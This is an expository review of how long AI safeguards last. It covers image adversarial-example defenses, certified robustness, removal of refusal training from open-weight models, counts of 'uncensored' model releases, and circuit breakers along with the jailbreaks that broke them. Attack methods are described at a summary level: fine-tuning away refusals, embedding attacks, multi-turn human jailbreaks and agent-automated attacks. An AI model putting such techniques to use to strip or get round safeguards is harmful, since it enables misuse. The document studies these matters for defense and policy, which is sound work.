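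Adversarial training's loss of three points of accuracy in almost three years is tiny compared with that of distillation, which lost all its protection in eight months. A strict reading of "does not do what its makers claimed" would count a defense as broken if its published accuracy later dropped by a single point. This would put adversarial training in the same category as defenses that fell from 80 per cent to nothing, so recording how much accuracy remains is more informative for this field.

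The defense makes a network less accurate on unaltered pictures. Mądry's network labelled about 87 per cent of them correctly, against 95 per cent for an ordinary network, but it also labelled nearly half of attacked pictures correctly. Training takes several times as much computing, because the computer has to attack every picture before the network learns from it. A network trained against one kind of alteration, such as small changes to every pixel, gets only limited protection against other kinds.

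Modest claims also help a defense survive. The paper on cascade adversarial training, the other ICLR defense that held, claimed only 16 per cent accuracy at about half the usual perturbation limit, and the re-examination found 15 per cent. Mądry's method achieves over 70 per cent at the same limit. Cascade adversarial training therefore counts as a success if defenses are judged by whether their claims survived, though few people would want to use it.

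Thermometer encoding, which recodes each pixel, was claimed to reach 80 per cent accuracy under attack when combined with adversarial training, but the true figure was 30 per cent or lower. This was worse than adversarial training alone, apparently because the encoding made the attack used during training too weak for the network to learn much from it. Adding a defense can therefore reduce protection while making the test results look better.

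### What a certificate promises

Certified defenses come with a proof that no alteration to the input below a certain size can change the model's answer. Future attacks can't break this guarantee unless the proof or the program contains a mistake, so these defenses are the closest in the field to being unbreakable.

Randomized smoothing is the best-known method. The defender makes many copies of a picture, adds random noise to each, asks the network to label them all and takes the most common label. If the network says "dog" for a large enough majority of the noisy copies, a small change to the original picture can't shift that majority. In February 2019 Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved exactly how large a change this rules out. If the noise has standard deviation σ and at least a share p of noisy copies get the winning label, with p above one half, the answer is safe for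 every change of length less than

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p).

Φ⁻¹ converts the share p into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. With σ = 0.25 and p = 97.7 per cent, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 2, so R is about 0.5. More noise gives a larger radius only if the network can still recognise the pictures, which gets harder as the noise increases.

The length of a change to an image is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. A change of length 0.5, the certified radius, could move a single color value by half the brightness range. Spread evenly over the roughly 150,000 values in a standard picture from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, it would move each value by about a third of one brightness step. The usual test on CIFAR-10 allows every value to change by 8 steps, which in the ImageNet picture would give a length of about 12, or 24 times the certified radius.

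Cohen and his colleagues certified correct answers for 49 per cent of ImageNet test pictures at a radius of 0.5, but only 19 per cent at a radius of 2. The network that reached 49 per cent got 67 per cent of unaltered pictures right, while a comparable ordinary network gets about 76 per cent. The defender also has to run the network on some 100,000 noisy copies to certify one picture, and because these copies are a sample, the certificate has a small stated chance of being wrong.

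The guarantee has held since 2019, but it is narrower than the word "certified" suggests. It ensures only that pictures close to the one submitted will get the same label. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) describes an attack by Ghiasi and colleagues that alters pictures by more than the certified amount, in ways people still don't notice. The defended classifier then gives the wrong label together with a "spoofed" certificate. This doesn't contradict the proof, but it would mislead a user who took the certificate to mean that the label was correct.

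### Image robustness in 2025 and 2026

Nobody has solved the problem, but adversarial training has improved since 2017. By 2024 the best networks classified about 74 per cent of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly under AutoAttack, compared with 44 per cent for Mądry's network. They classified about 94 per cent of unaltered pictures correctly. Most of the gain came from larger networks and much more training data, including artificial pictures. The best networks still misclassify about a quarter of the pictures under attack, even though the test has only ten categories and uses tiny photographs.

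Some newer research concerns measurement. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) compares attacks and warns that a ready-made attack program can mislead if nobody has checked it carefully, because a badly written attack makes any defense look strong. *VanillaBench* (2026) is a benchmark that measures how much accuracy networks lose on ordinary pictures when they are made more robust.

Attackers have broken defenses for language models, as they earlier broke those for image classifiers. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues bypassed twelve recent defenses against harmful requests and hidden instructions. Their attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of these defenses, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

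### How many hours a break takes

*A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks* (Carlini, September 2020) includes a recording of a complete attack on a defense that planted a trap in the network during training and flagged any picture that resembled the trap. Two and a half hours after Carlini first looked at the code, the defense caught none of the altered pictures, even at a setting where it would wrongly flag one ordinary picture in ten. The designers had tried essentially the same attack and reported that it failed, and Carlini could not explain the difference. The designers amended the defense before its final publication, and Carlini did not test the amended version.

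Carlini wrote that two and a half hours was not unusual for an attack, and that the attacks on the thirteen defenses of 2020 had taken similarly long. Some of those defenses had been public for more than a year, so the number of months they survived mostly reflects how long it took for a capable person to look at them. The attack times are those of a specialist, though, since Carlini had been breaking such defenses for four years by then.

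Tramèr and colleagues had concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated" and always need tuning by hand. Five years later, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, tested whether AI agents could carry out such attacks. They gave each agent a defense's code and a thousand images, and the agent succeeded if its changes to the images cut accuracy to less than half its original level. The test has 51 implementations of published defenses, as researchers released or rebuilt them, and 24 cleaner versions written for a self-study course.

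| Version of the benchmark | Published code | Course exercises |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025, best single agent on each set | 21% | 75% |
| July 2025, several agents combined | 37% | 87% |

The July figures come from the conference version of *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025). Claude Opus 4 alone broke 30 per cent of the published defenses, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model about a year older, broke 13 per cent.

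In the March version, an attempt cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defense. The agents needed 24 to 56 hours on a machine with one graphics processor, apparently for all 75 defenses together, which would be 19 to 45 minutes each. For the defenses they could break, the agents did in less than an hour what had taken an expert an afternoon.

The defenses that the agents couldn't break were not necessarily strong. No agent in the March test broke any of the 16 defenses written with an old version of a machine-learning library, because the agents kept calling functions that version doesn't have. Even the best agent got only 31 of the 51 implementations into a form it could attack. Agents also did much worse on research code than on course exercises with similar defenses, which suggests that messy code was protecting many of them. Conversely, a success in the benchmark doesn't prove that the original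 defense is broken, since Carlini and colleagues may have simplified it or chosen poor settings. All these scores come from models from mid-2025 or earlier, and current agents are much more capable.

Researchers now automate attacks on language-model defenses too. *AutoDojo* (2026) tests ten defenses against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads. Its attacking program adapts to each defense using only the model's visible behavior, and the results show that fixed tests often overstate the protection. In *Claudini*, AI agents devise new attack methods that work better than published ones. So far, published tests have mostly shortened how long already released defenses last. If designers can run such attacks before release, weak defenses may never reach the public, and the defenses that do should last longer.

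### Which defenses anyone tested

Tramèr and colleagues broke all thirteen defenses they attacked, but these were not a random sample, so the result can't be read as a failure rate for defenses in general. They chose defenses that leading conferences had accepted and that illustrated different ideas, and they left out any that they expected to fail in the same way as one already on the list. They fixed the list before attacking and reported every result, so no selected defense survived unreported. Readers still can't tell how many other defenses the team passed over because it saw no promising way to attack them.

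The two earlier groups were chosen by simpler rules. For the 2017 study, Carlini and Wagner took the first seven papers on detection. The 2018 study covered every ICLR defense that claimed to withstand a fully informed attacker, except two that came with proofs. Of the 16 papers in the two groups, 14 failed within nine months of release. Laplace's rule gives an 83 per cent chance that the next such defense will fail as quickly. One of the 14 proposed a way of recognising adversarial examples that its authors had not intended as a defense, but leaving it out lowers the estimate by only one percentage point.

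That estimate treats the papers as independent, but they weren't entirely. The seven broken ICLR defenses all relied on obfuscated gradients, so their failure resembles a class break, although the attackers needed several techniques to exploit them. The thirteen failures of 2020 are closer to independent, since no single strategy would have defeated all the defenses. The true failure rate for defenses in general could also be lower, because the estimate excludes certified methods, whose limited guarantees have held.

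Most published defenses have never had a serious outside test. To build their benchmark, Carlini and colleagues searched more than 600,000 papers and found 1,652 that seemed to propose defenses against adversarial examples. After removing false matches, near-duplicates and papers without code, they kept 211, but could get only 46 of these to run. By then, researchers had published breaks of over thirty peer-reviewed defenses, which is few compared with 211 distinct defenses. Many of the rest count as unbroken only because nobody has reported attacking them.

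Academic habits widen the gap. According to Carlini and colleagues, researchers generally don't consider breaking one more defense worth publishing, so attacks appear in batches of eight or ten that reveal some new kind of failure. A year may pass before a defense is included in a suitable batch, or someone may break it in an afternoon and never write it up. The field also depends on very few people, as Denuvo cracking did. Carlini is an author of every re-examination in the table of dates. At $3.74 per defense, agents could try to break all 211 for less than $800, if the code still ran.

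Choosing defenses for their variety also affects the count. Dozens of published defenses are variants of adversarial training, but the 2020 study and the benchmark were both designed to include few that resemble each other. This helps researchers learn from each attack, but it means that one failed new idea counts as much as a whole family of methods that have mostly lost a few points of accuracy. Judging by the record, a new variant of adversarial training is likely to lose some accuracy. The 83 per cent estimate is better suited to a defense that relies on a new and unproven idea.

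## Refusal training in open-weight models

Someone who has downloaded a language model can remove its refusals with a little further training, so they don't need to find an input that fools it, as attackers of image classifiers do.

### What refusal training leaves in place

Refusal training changes which requests a model declines but leaves its knowledge in place. A model that declines to write malicious software can still program, and it needs that ability to help people with ordinary bugs. Anyone who has the weights can train the model further to answer rather than refuse. This takes little computation, because the model has nothing new to learn.

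OpenAI confirmed this with gpt-oss-120b before releasing it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes a version that OpenAI trained to refuse almost no unsafe requests, and which answered graduate-level science questions as well as the original. On a set of long written questions about biological threats, the ordinary model scored zero because it declined to answer. After OpenAI removed the refusals and gave the model extra training in biology, it scored higher than human experts. The extra training accounts for part of that gain, so the general science result is clearer evidence that removing refusals does little to reduce a model's abilities.

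Developing a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* reviews experiments in removing models' safeguards. In one, Simon Lermen and colleagues spent less than $200 on computing to undo the refusal training of Meta's largest Llama 2 chat model. In another, a team removed the protections of a hosted model through a service that let customers retrain it. Unlike Meta, the company running such a service can screen customers' training data or shut the service down.

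A small part of a model's network may also determine whether it refuses, according to a 2024 finding by Andrew Arditi and colleagues described in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026).

### Release dates and first reports of removal

Reliable dates for the first removal of a model's refusal training are scarce. People who alter a model usually just post it on Hugging Face, the main site for downloading open-weight models, and journalists and researchers notice later, if at all. The dates below come from research papers, official reports and the press.

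| Model | Weights released | Removal shown in a published test | Altered copy public | Longest possible survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 18 July 2023 | October 2023 | not established | 15 weeks |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | not established | by August 2025 | 7 months |
| gpt-oss | August 2025 | August 2025 | not established | under a month |
| GLM-5.2 | 16 June 2026 | not established | not established | not established |
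| Kimi K3 | due by 27 July 2026 | not established | not established | not established |
| GLM-5.3 | late August 2026 | 29 September 2026 | by early October 2026 | about 5 weeks |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 4 November 2026 | not established | by 11 November 2026 | 1 week |

*Forecasting Open-Weight AI Model Growth on HuggingFace* (2025) is the source for Llama 2's release date, and Lermen's paper appeared in October 2023. In the month it released gpt-oss, OpenAI published an account of removing the model's refusals itself. TechInformed confirms that Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3, but there is no reliable date for the first altered version of either that model or GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai.

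The DeepSeek-R1 entry is the weakest of those with a date. Wallace and colleagues cite three "uncensored" versions that were public when they wrote. One mainly removed political censorship, and the other two were versions of much smaller models that DeepSeek had trained to imitate R1.

Every interval in the last column is a maximum. Stokel-Walker found an "unrestricted" Kimi K3.1 on Hugging Face a week after Moonshot released the weights, but somebody could have posted it on the second day. Such cases are left-censored, meaning the failure happened at some unknown time before the first check. The ordinary Kaplan–Meier calculation can use a minimum survival time but not a maximum. Treating these figures as exact would make refusal training seem to last longer than it does.

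The figures in the column also depend on how soon someone looked, so their fall from months to days doesn't establish that removal has sped up. The figure for Kimi K3.1 is short because a journalist happened to look that week. In 2023 few people were looking, and an altered Llama 2 could have been public for weeks before any paper mentioned one.

The safeguards on the models without dates have almost certainly been broken too. So many people now alter open-weight models that it would be very surprising if nobody had altered gpt-oss in sixteen months. Hugging Face records when each model appeared, so a researcher should be able to get better dates by looking up the earliest altered version of each major release.

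Advertising a model as unrestricted is weaker evidence that its safeguards have been broken than testing it. The person who advertised the unrestricted Kimi K3.1 also offers an altered GLM-5.3 and claims that it refuses only 7.5 per cent of harmful requests. That figure is the producer's own, and it doesn't show whether the altered model is still as capable as the original. Better evidence comes from Anthropic's researchers, who removed GLM-5.3's restrictions themselves and found that it then complied with every harmful request in one set of tests, according to Stokel-Walker. If only such tests counted, Kimi K3.1 Pro would also have no date for when its safeguards were broken.

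### Counting altered models

Three counts of altered models on Hugging Face give some idea of the scale.

| Count by | Period | Altered models | How they were found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | April 2023 to March 2025 | 11,598 | software trained on known examples |
| 10a Labs | January 2024 to March 2026 | 3,471 originals and 8,164 repackaged copies | keyword search, then sorting by an AI model |
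| Stokel-Walker | July 2026 | over 6,500 | labels describing models as uncensored |

Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, searched more than 700,000 models and found that the number of new altered models rose from 42 in April 2023, three months before Llama 2, to 872 in March 2025. The altered models averaged 15,461 downloads each, or about 179 million in total. That average is misleading because only 8 per cent of the models had passed 10,000 downloads, so a few very popular ones must account for most of the total. Download counts can also overstate the number of users, since one person or automated system can download the same file many times.

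In *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), the security firm 10a Labs distinguished producers, who remove refusals from models, from repackagers, who compress the altered models to run on home computers. It found at least 1,055 producers, most of whom had published only one altered model. Three repackaging accounts made 52 per cent of the copies. Each altered model had an average of 2.4 copies, usually under someone else's account, so deleting the altered model itself does little to reduce the supply. Deleting the work of a few repackagers would do more. Hugging Face no longer hosts the account that ranked second among repackagers, but other copies of the models it repackaged are still available.

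People published about 89 original models with refusal training removed each month until November 2025, and about 338 a month afterwards, once free software had automated most of the work. Something similar happened to Denuvo in 2026, when a general bypass replaced the slow work of cracking each game. Many more people can alter a newly released model now than could alter Meta's in 2023.

None of the counts is precise. In the 10a Labs study, an AI model sorted 17,727 search results and rejected 30 per cent of them as irrelevant, but nobody checked a sample by hand for errors. The study counted pages on the site, and several pages may offer the same weights. It also left out Chinese hosting sites, private collections and direct downloads. Lin and colleagues used a different method and period, so the two studies' similar totals of roughly 12,000 don't confirm each other. Counts based on labels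 miss altered models whose names don't reveal the change.

A 2025 study by Sokhansanj, which 10a Labs cites, found that the altered models it tested answered 74.1 per cent of unsafe requests. Some of the models in these totals therefore had their refusal training removed poorly or only in part. This matters little for survival times, because one good removal is enough to break a release's safeguard.

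### Official assessments in 2026

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes refusal training as "often easily reversible with access to the weights". *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) at NIST in the US, makes the same point about models that people run on their own machines. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 only as Z.ai released it, so it treats the refusal scores as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

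*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls the safeguards of open-weight models "relatively easy to remove" and asks developers to test for the worst misuse, including deliberate retraining. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) judged the technical methods for reducing these risks immature. The 2026 edition adds that the robustness of safeguards is still hard to evaluate reliably, so their effectiveness against real attackers remains uncertain.

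In several of these tests, the models hardly refused even before modification. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious questions about hacking but none of the ten tasks that required it to build working attacks on software. A joint evaluation, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), found that Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting such attacks either. UK AISI reports that safeguards barely impeded its tests of recent open-weight models. A survival time means very little for this kind of misuse because the unaltered model already helps.

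That may be partly deliberate, because people who find flaws in order to fix them need the same skills, and a model that refused all such work would be useless to them. But a developer's claims about refusals may therefore cover much less than a reader would assume.

### Testing the model without its refusals

If refusals are likely to be removed within weeks, a developer can plan for that and assess how dangerous the model would be without them. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with technical expertise, good training software and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. As such an attacker might, they removed the model's refusals and trained it to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking.

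They compared the results with OpenAI's hosted model o3 and with the best open-weight models of the time, from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" level of danger, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help towards creating a known threat. They included the open-weight models because a new release adds little danger if people can already download something as capable.

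In biology, the retrained model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four tests and did worse on the other three. It fell short of human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. On tests run with the non-profit SecureBio, it scored about the same as o3 and roughly 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek's R1. In hacking, the extra training made almost no difference. The model remained below o3 and completed none of the simulated network attacks without hints. It had never refused the hacking tests, so removing refusals could not raise its scores.

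OpenAI's safety advisory group relied on this work when it judged that gpt-oss-120b stayed below the High level. The reasoning is sound within its limits, because if a model is harmless without its refusals, its safety doesn't depend on how long they last.

The study's limits biased this conclusion in both directions. Wallace and colleagues used fairly small training sets and simple tools, and they acknowledge that they may have underestimated what an attacker could achieve. They also didn't retrain the rival open-weight models, which made those models look weaker than they could have been and gpt-oss look like more of an advance than it was. The margin in biology was also thin. OpenAI had begun treating another of its products, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology only weeks earlier, so the threshold can't have been far above o3.

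The worst-case test also measures only what one team could get out of a model with the methods of mid-2025, and later attackers will have better ones. Wallace and colleagues were more worried about later models. They warn that even small open-weight models could reach the High level if progress continues, and that a series of releases could get there gradually, with each adding only a little to what was already available.

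None of the models in OpenAI's study could complete a simulated network attack without hints. A year later, in 2026, Kimi K3 carried out one of the agencies' simulated attacks from start to finish in one of ten attempts. The attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. According to UK AISI, the leading open-weight models now match the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier. A developer who repeats OpenAI's test on such a model may well find a reason not to release it, and refusal training could not change that result.

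### Holding back the weights

On 14 August 2026, Z.ai announced that it would withhold GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). During that time, only selected security partners could use the model, in controlled settings. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* confirms that Z.ai released the weights after that evaluation. It contrasts these temporary guardrails with the permanent ones at OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using their strongest hacking models.

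Baptista and Chen of Reuters report that Z.ai said it had added screening of risky requests, monitoring of the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks. Only the training is part of the weights, so someone who downloads GLM-5.3 and runs it themselves can leave out the screening and monitoring without retraining the model.

GLM-5.3's refusal training was apparently not strong. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, report that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of their simulated tests. They work for Anthropic, a competitor that keeps its own weights private, but CAISI's findings on the previous GLM model are consistent with theirs.

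In November Z.ai and Concordia AI, a Chinese organisation that works on AI safety, published a general policy for such releases. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, say that developers should judge an open-weight model by the most that a well-resourced attacker could get out of it, and should set the limit for dangerous abilities lower than for a hosted model. They sort models into three zones:

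- In the green zone a developer may publish the weights, provided that the risk is acceptable even for versions that somebody has stripped of safeguards or retrained for harm.
- In the yellow zone the developer should restrict or stage the release, for example by giving access only to approved researchers.
- In the red zone the developer should suspend it.

This goes further than most earlier practice, which Wallace and colleagues criticise for reporting only how often the released version refuses. The framework also cites evidence that the difference in dangerous ability between a safeguarded model and one with its safeguards removed grows with model size. If so, a developer that relies on refusals takes a greater risk with each larger release.

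Staging a release helps modestly by giving security teams time to use the model on their own software before attackers can. Two weeks is enough to find flaws, though often not to fix them everywhere. Once the weights are out, the delay does not affect how long the refusals last. An altered version of GLM-5.3 was public within about six weeks of the release.

### Casual and accidental misuse

A developer could fairly object that all these dates measure the wrong thing. On this view, refusal training is meant to turn away people who ask a dangerous question on impulse, and to keep a business's customer-service assistant from answering one. It was never meant to stop someone prepared to retrain the model. OpenAI conceded this for gpt-oss, so by a strict definition an altered copy doesn't count as a break.

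CAISI put 30 openly malicious hacking requests to GLM-5.2, and the model refused most of them, even when the testers added the most effective of 30 publicly known jailbreaks. The jailbreaks tended to make its answers less detailed, so a casual user who copied one from the internet might have gained nothing. Most people also run a model without modifying it, and for them the safeguard lasts as long as they use the original.

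But a casual user can find an altered version as well as the original. Tse and colleagues divide potential attackers into four groups, from ordinary users who never touch the weights to organisations with the resources of an AI developer. They argue that the connections between the groups matter more than any one group, because ordinary users can download a model whose safeguards a skilled team has removed. The 8,164 repackaged copies that 10a Labs counted are meant to make this easy. About 41 per cent of the altered models in that study have between 3 and 8 billion weights, a size that suits a laptop or a home graphics card. 10a Labs also classed a quarter of 1,643 software projects built on altered models as explicitly malicious, and some of the projects are chatbots that require no technical knowledge.

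Size still protects the largest models to some extent. Kimi K3.1 Pro is far too big for a home computer, and Tse and colleagues accept that misuse of such models is likely to be concentrated among well-resourced groups. An ordinary person who wants a version with its refusals removed needs someone else to host it. Companies already sell hosted access to smaller altered models, so the obstacle is mostly cost, which is falling.

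Retraining a model on harmless material can also weaken its refusals, as Qi and colleagues showed in 2023 and *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* notes. One of the main reasons for publishing weights is to let others adapt the model. A firm that adapts one to its own documents may therefore lose some of the safeguard without meaning to, and may not notice unless it tests the model again.

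Some models fail to refuse harmful requests even when nobody has altered them. In CAISI's tests, one DeepSeek model complied with every request for help with hacking and online scams, according to Just Security. A developer who wants its safeguards judged by how well they prevent casual misuse first has to make sure the unaltered model refuses such requests.

Survival time is a poor measure of what refusals do for ordinary users. A better measure would combine the share of harmful requests that go to unaltered copies with how often those copies refuse them. Testers can measure the refusal rate, but nobody can observe the requests, and download counts don't show who is asking for what.

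## Circuit breakers and related safeguards inside the model

Even when nobody alters the weights, a model trained to refuse often continues a harmful answer once it has begun one, so an attacker may only need to get past the first few words. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (6 June 2024), Zou, Phan and colleagues proposed a safeguard that interrupts the answer by disrupting the internal activity that produces it. Several of them worked at or advised Gray Swan, an AI security company.

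### How a circuit breaker works

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each layer of the model turns each token into a new list of numbers, called its representation. In the 8-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 3, the list has 4,096 numbers at each of 32 layers. The list can be pictured as an arrow in a space with 4,096 dimensions, where arrows for related meanings tend to point in similar directions. A circuit breaker changes the model's weights so that harmful text produces an arrow in an unrelated direction. The later layers can't make much use of the resulting representation, so the answer tends to break down into nonsense.

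The training uses two collections of text. One contains harmful requests and answers. The other contains ordinary conversations, plus some refusals so that the model keeps refusing. The computer also keeps an unchanged copy of the original model for comparison. For harmful text, it tries to reduce

L_s = ReLU(cos(r(x_s), r′(x_s))).

Here x_s is a harmful text, r(x_s) is its representation in the original model, and r′(x_s) is its representation in the model under training. The cosine (cos) is 1 if the two representations point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles, and negative if they point in opposing directions. ReLU turns negative values into 0, so training stops pushing the representations apart once they are at right angles. If each representation had only two numbers, moving from (3, 4) to (4, 3) would give a cosine of 0.96, which is hardly a change, while moving to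 (4, −3) would give 0.

For an ordinary text x_r, the computer tries to reduce

L_r = ‖r(x_r) − r′(x_r)‖,

the distance between the old and new arrows. It minimises both together as L = c_s L_s + c_r L_r. The multiplier c_s starts large and shrinks during training while c_r grows, so the early steps mostly disrupt harmful activity and the later ones increasingly protect everything else. Zou and colleagues applied this at two layers and needed 20 minutes on one graphics processor.

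Refusal training specifies the answer a model should give to a harmful request, whereas a circuit breaker specifies none. Because a circuit breaker acts on the representation of harmful content and not on the wording of the request, it should also work against prompts that its designers did not anticipate. In one test, the model's activity began to change while it was still processing harmful text that the testers had supplied, before it had written anything.

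Circuit breakers are named after the switch that cuts off an electric current, and the method itself is called representation rerouting. Readers who know interpretability research may misunderstand the name, because in that field a circuit is a set of connected parts of a network that researchers have traced to a particular computation. Representation rerouting doesn't involve tracing such circuits.

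### Claims and costs

The main tests used two small open-weight models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, and harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard collection for comparing attacks and defenses. The figures below give the percentage of harmful requests each version answered, averaged over one test without an attack and four with different attacks. The figures also cover probes, which only read the model's activity and stop the answer if that activity looks harmful.

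| Safeguard | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training only | 80.6% | 32.6% |
| With a simple probe | 19.0% | 9.0% |
| With a small neural network as probe | 14.3% | 6.8% |
| With circuit breakers | 11.2% | 3.1% |

The safeguard had little effect on the models' ordinary ability. Mistral's average score on six tests of knowledge and reasoning stayed at 65.4, and Llama's fell from 68.8 to 68.3. Llama refused 6.2 per cent of harmless requests from real conversations, up from 2.2 per cent.

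Zou and colleagues also reported good results beyond text chat. When they attacked a model that reads pictures with altered images, it complied with 14 per cent of harmful requests, down from 91 per cent. When they forced an AI agent to begin a harmful action, it complied with 14 per cent of requests, down from 82 per cent. Their strongest version, a Llama 3 8B model called Cygnet, resisted every attack in the paper.

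"Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers" claimed that the method works "even in the presence of powerful unseen attacks", but limited the claim to harmful content and single-turn conversations. The protection also depended on what the training data covered. A version trained only on cybercrime generalised less well to other kinds of harm than one trained on broader categories.

### The re-evaluations

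Gray Swan published the code and models in July 2024. A few days later, about five weeks after the paper came out, the research group Confirm Labs reported in *Breaking Circuit Breakers* that one of its attacks easily broke the protected model and another had moderate success.

The evidence for the moderate vulnerability was thin. In the LessWrong discussion of *breaking circuit breakers*, one reader objected that Confirm Labs had tuned the attack behind this finding on a single example and tested it on the same one. Confirm Labs replied that it had succeeded on only the fourth try. Another commenter argued that a single failure is informative when the claim is about the worst case. The first reader partly agreed, but warned that apparent jailbreaks often fail when a request requires detailed knowledge.

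Confirm Labs also found that refusals of harmless requests that sound suspicious rose from 4 to 38.5 per cent. The protected model refused to help someone who was ill with Covid and wanted treatment "without breaking the law". This is consistent with the small increase that Zou and colleagues had measured, because most real conversations never come near a forbidden subject. But it means that some of the added robustness came from refusing suspicious-sounding requests more readily, which is an easy way to improve any safety score. That can't have been the whole explanation, since another commenter found that the model also detected veiled threats containing no alarming words.

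Schwinn and Geisler did more damage that month. They strengthened an attack from the original paper, and the model had no measurable robustness to the new version. Zou and colleagues had reported success rates of 9.6 per cent against Llama and 15.7 per cent against Mistral for the earlier version. The attack feeds numbers directly into the model in place of words, so anyone who has downloaded the weights can use it, but a customer of a hosted service normally can't. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) cites Schwinn and Geisler's report as a break.

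In August 2024, Li, Han and colleagues tested these defenses with human attackers in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*. Experienced testers used a chat window, without access to the weights, and had at most 30 minutes per attempt on each of 240 harmful requests. They succeeded on 70.4 per cent of the requests against Cygnet, for which the original paper had reported zero. They also did better against Cygnet than against the ordinary circuit-breaker model, although Cygnet had resisted automated attacks better.

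Li and colleagues caution against comparing the human and automated figures directly. About 92 per cent of the successful attacks across all the defenses they tested took more than one turn, and Zou and colleagues made no claim about longer conversations.

Cygnet did better in a public contest. Gray Swan (2024) opened its Jailbreaking Championship on 7 September, with 25 models and $40,000 in prizes. Eventually, 631 participants made about 100,000 attempts. The company's summary gives no results for individual models. Croft, a contestant, reports in *Surviving Power Outages, Beta Bugs, and Exploits* that nobody broke the three Cygnet models in the first 24 hours, that Gray Swan therefore extended the contest to a month, and that the three models were still unbroken when it ended.

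Contestants had to succeed with a single prompt, which suits a defense designed for single turns. Croft also says automated filters redacted answers from many of the models before she could claim a win. Gray Swan both organised the contest and made Cygnet, and this is one contestant's account. Still, a month of paid attempts by hundreds of people is a more serious test than most published defenses get. A commenter on the Confirm Labs post had written in July that someone jailbroke Cygnet in three hours. Both reports could be true if the rules or the versions differed.

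The most complete failure came in October 2025, when Nasr and colleagues attacked circuit breakers as one of twelve defenses and succeeded on every HarmBench request they tried.

| Date | Test | Time since the paper | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Confirm Labs | 5 weeks | Broken in the cases shown |
| July 2024 | Schwinn and Geisler | 6 weeks | Fully broken, for attackers with the weights |
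| August 2024 | Li and colleagues | 12 weeks | Cygnet failed on 70.4% of requests, mostly in longer conversations |
| September to October 2024 | Gray Swan's contest | 3 to 4 months | Cygnet reportedly unbroken by single prompts |
| October 2025 | Nasr and colleagues | 16 months | Failed on 100% of requests |

By the definition used here, circuit breakers lasted five or six weeks, until a public demonstration contradicted a specific claim in the paper. The August test found a limit that the designers had partly acknowledged, so it reduced the method's practical value more than it refuted the paper's claims. The figure could be 16 months if only a complete failure on the paper's main benchmark counted, but that standard would leave out the attackers who matter most for open-weight models.

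### Did it still make attacks harder?

Gray Swan's *Frontier Research That Has Defined the AI Security Field* still calls circuit breakers "the first adversarially robust alignment technique", a claim that is hard to defend after 2025. A more modest claim is that the method makes attackers work harder. One commenter on the Confirm Labs post argued that if a standard attack needed four times as many runs to succeed, and then succeeded only sometimes, this would be a very strong result. Confirm Labs called the circuit breakers paper "a major step forward".

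The human tests don't show how much effort circuit breakers added for attackers. A successful attack took 13.9 minutes on average against the ordinary circuit-breaker model and 16.5 against Cygnet, but Li and colleagues give no time for an undefended model. The averages also exclude failed attempts. Nasr and colleagues argue that any defense that can be broken with a day of computing on a cluster of graphics processors has no real computational security, because many attackers can afford that.

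Making attacks take more effort protects a hosted model more than a downloaded one. If an attack takes hundreds of attempts, the company hosting the model has hundreds of chances to notice and close the account. No one monitors attempts on a downloaded copy, and a single success may be enough for the attacker.

Zou and colleagues designed circuit breakers against harmful prompts and didn't test them against retraining. Removing a circuit breaker by retraining the model would therefore not contradict the paper, but it would still leave an open-weight release exposed. Other methods, such as representation noising, are designed to resist retraining.

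One surprising result favors the method. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* studies models deliberately built to hide an ability unless the user gives a password. A fixed change to the model's internal activity recovered 99 per cent of the hidden ability when the password lock was plain. When the lock used representation rerouting, the same change made the model slightly worse, and even retraining recovered at most 19 per cent. But the experiment involved only four training runs, and the paper claims only that these particular fixed changes failed.

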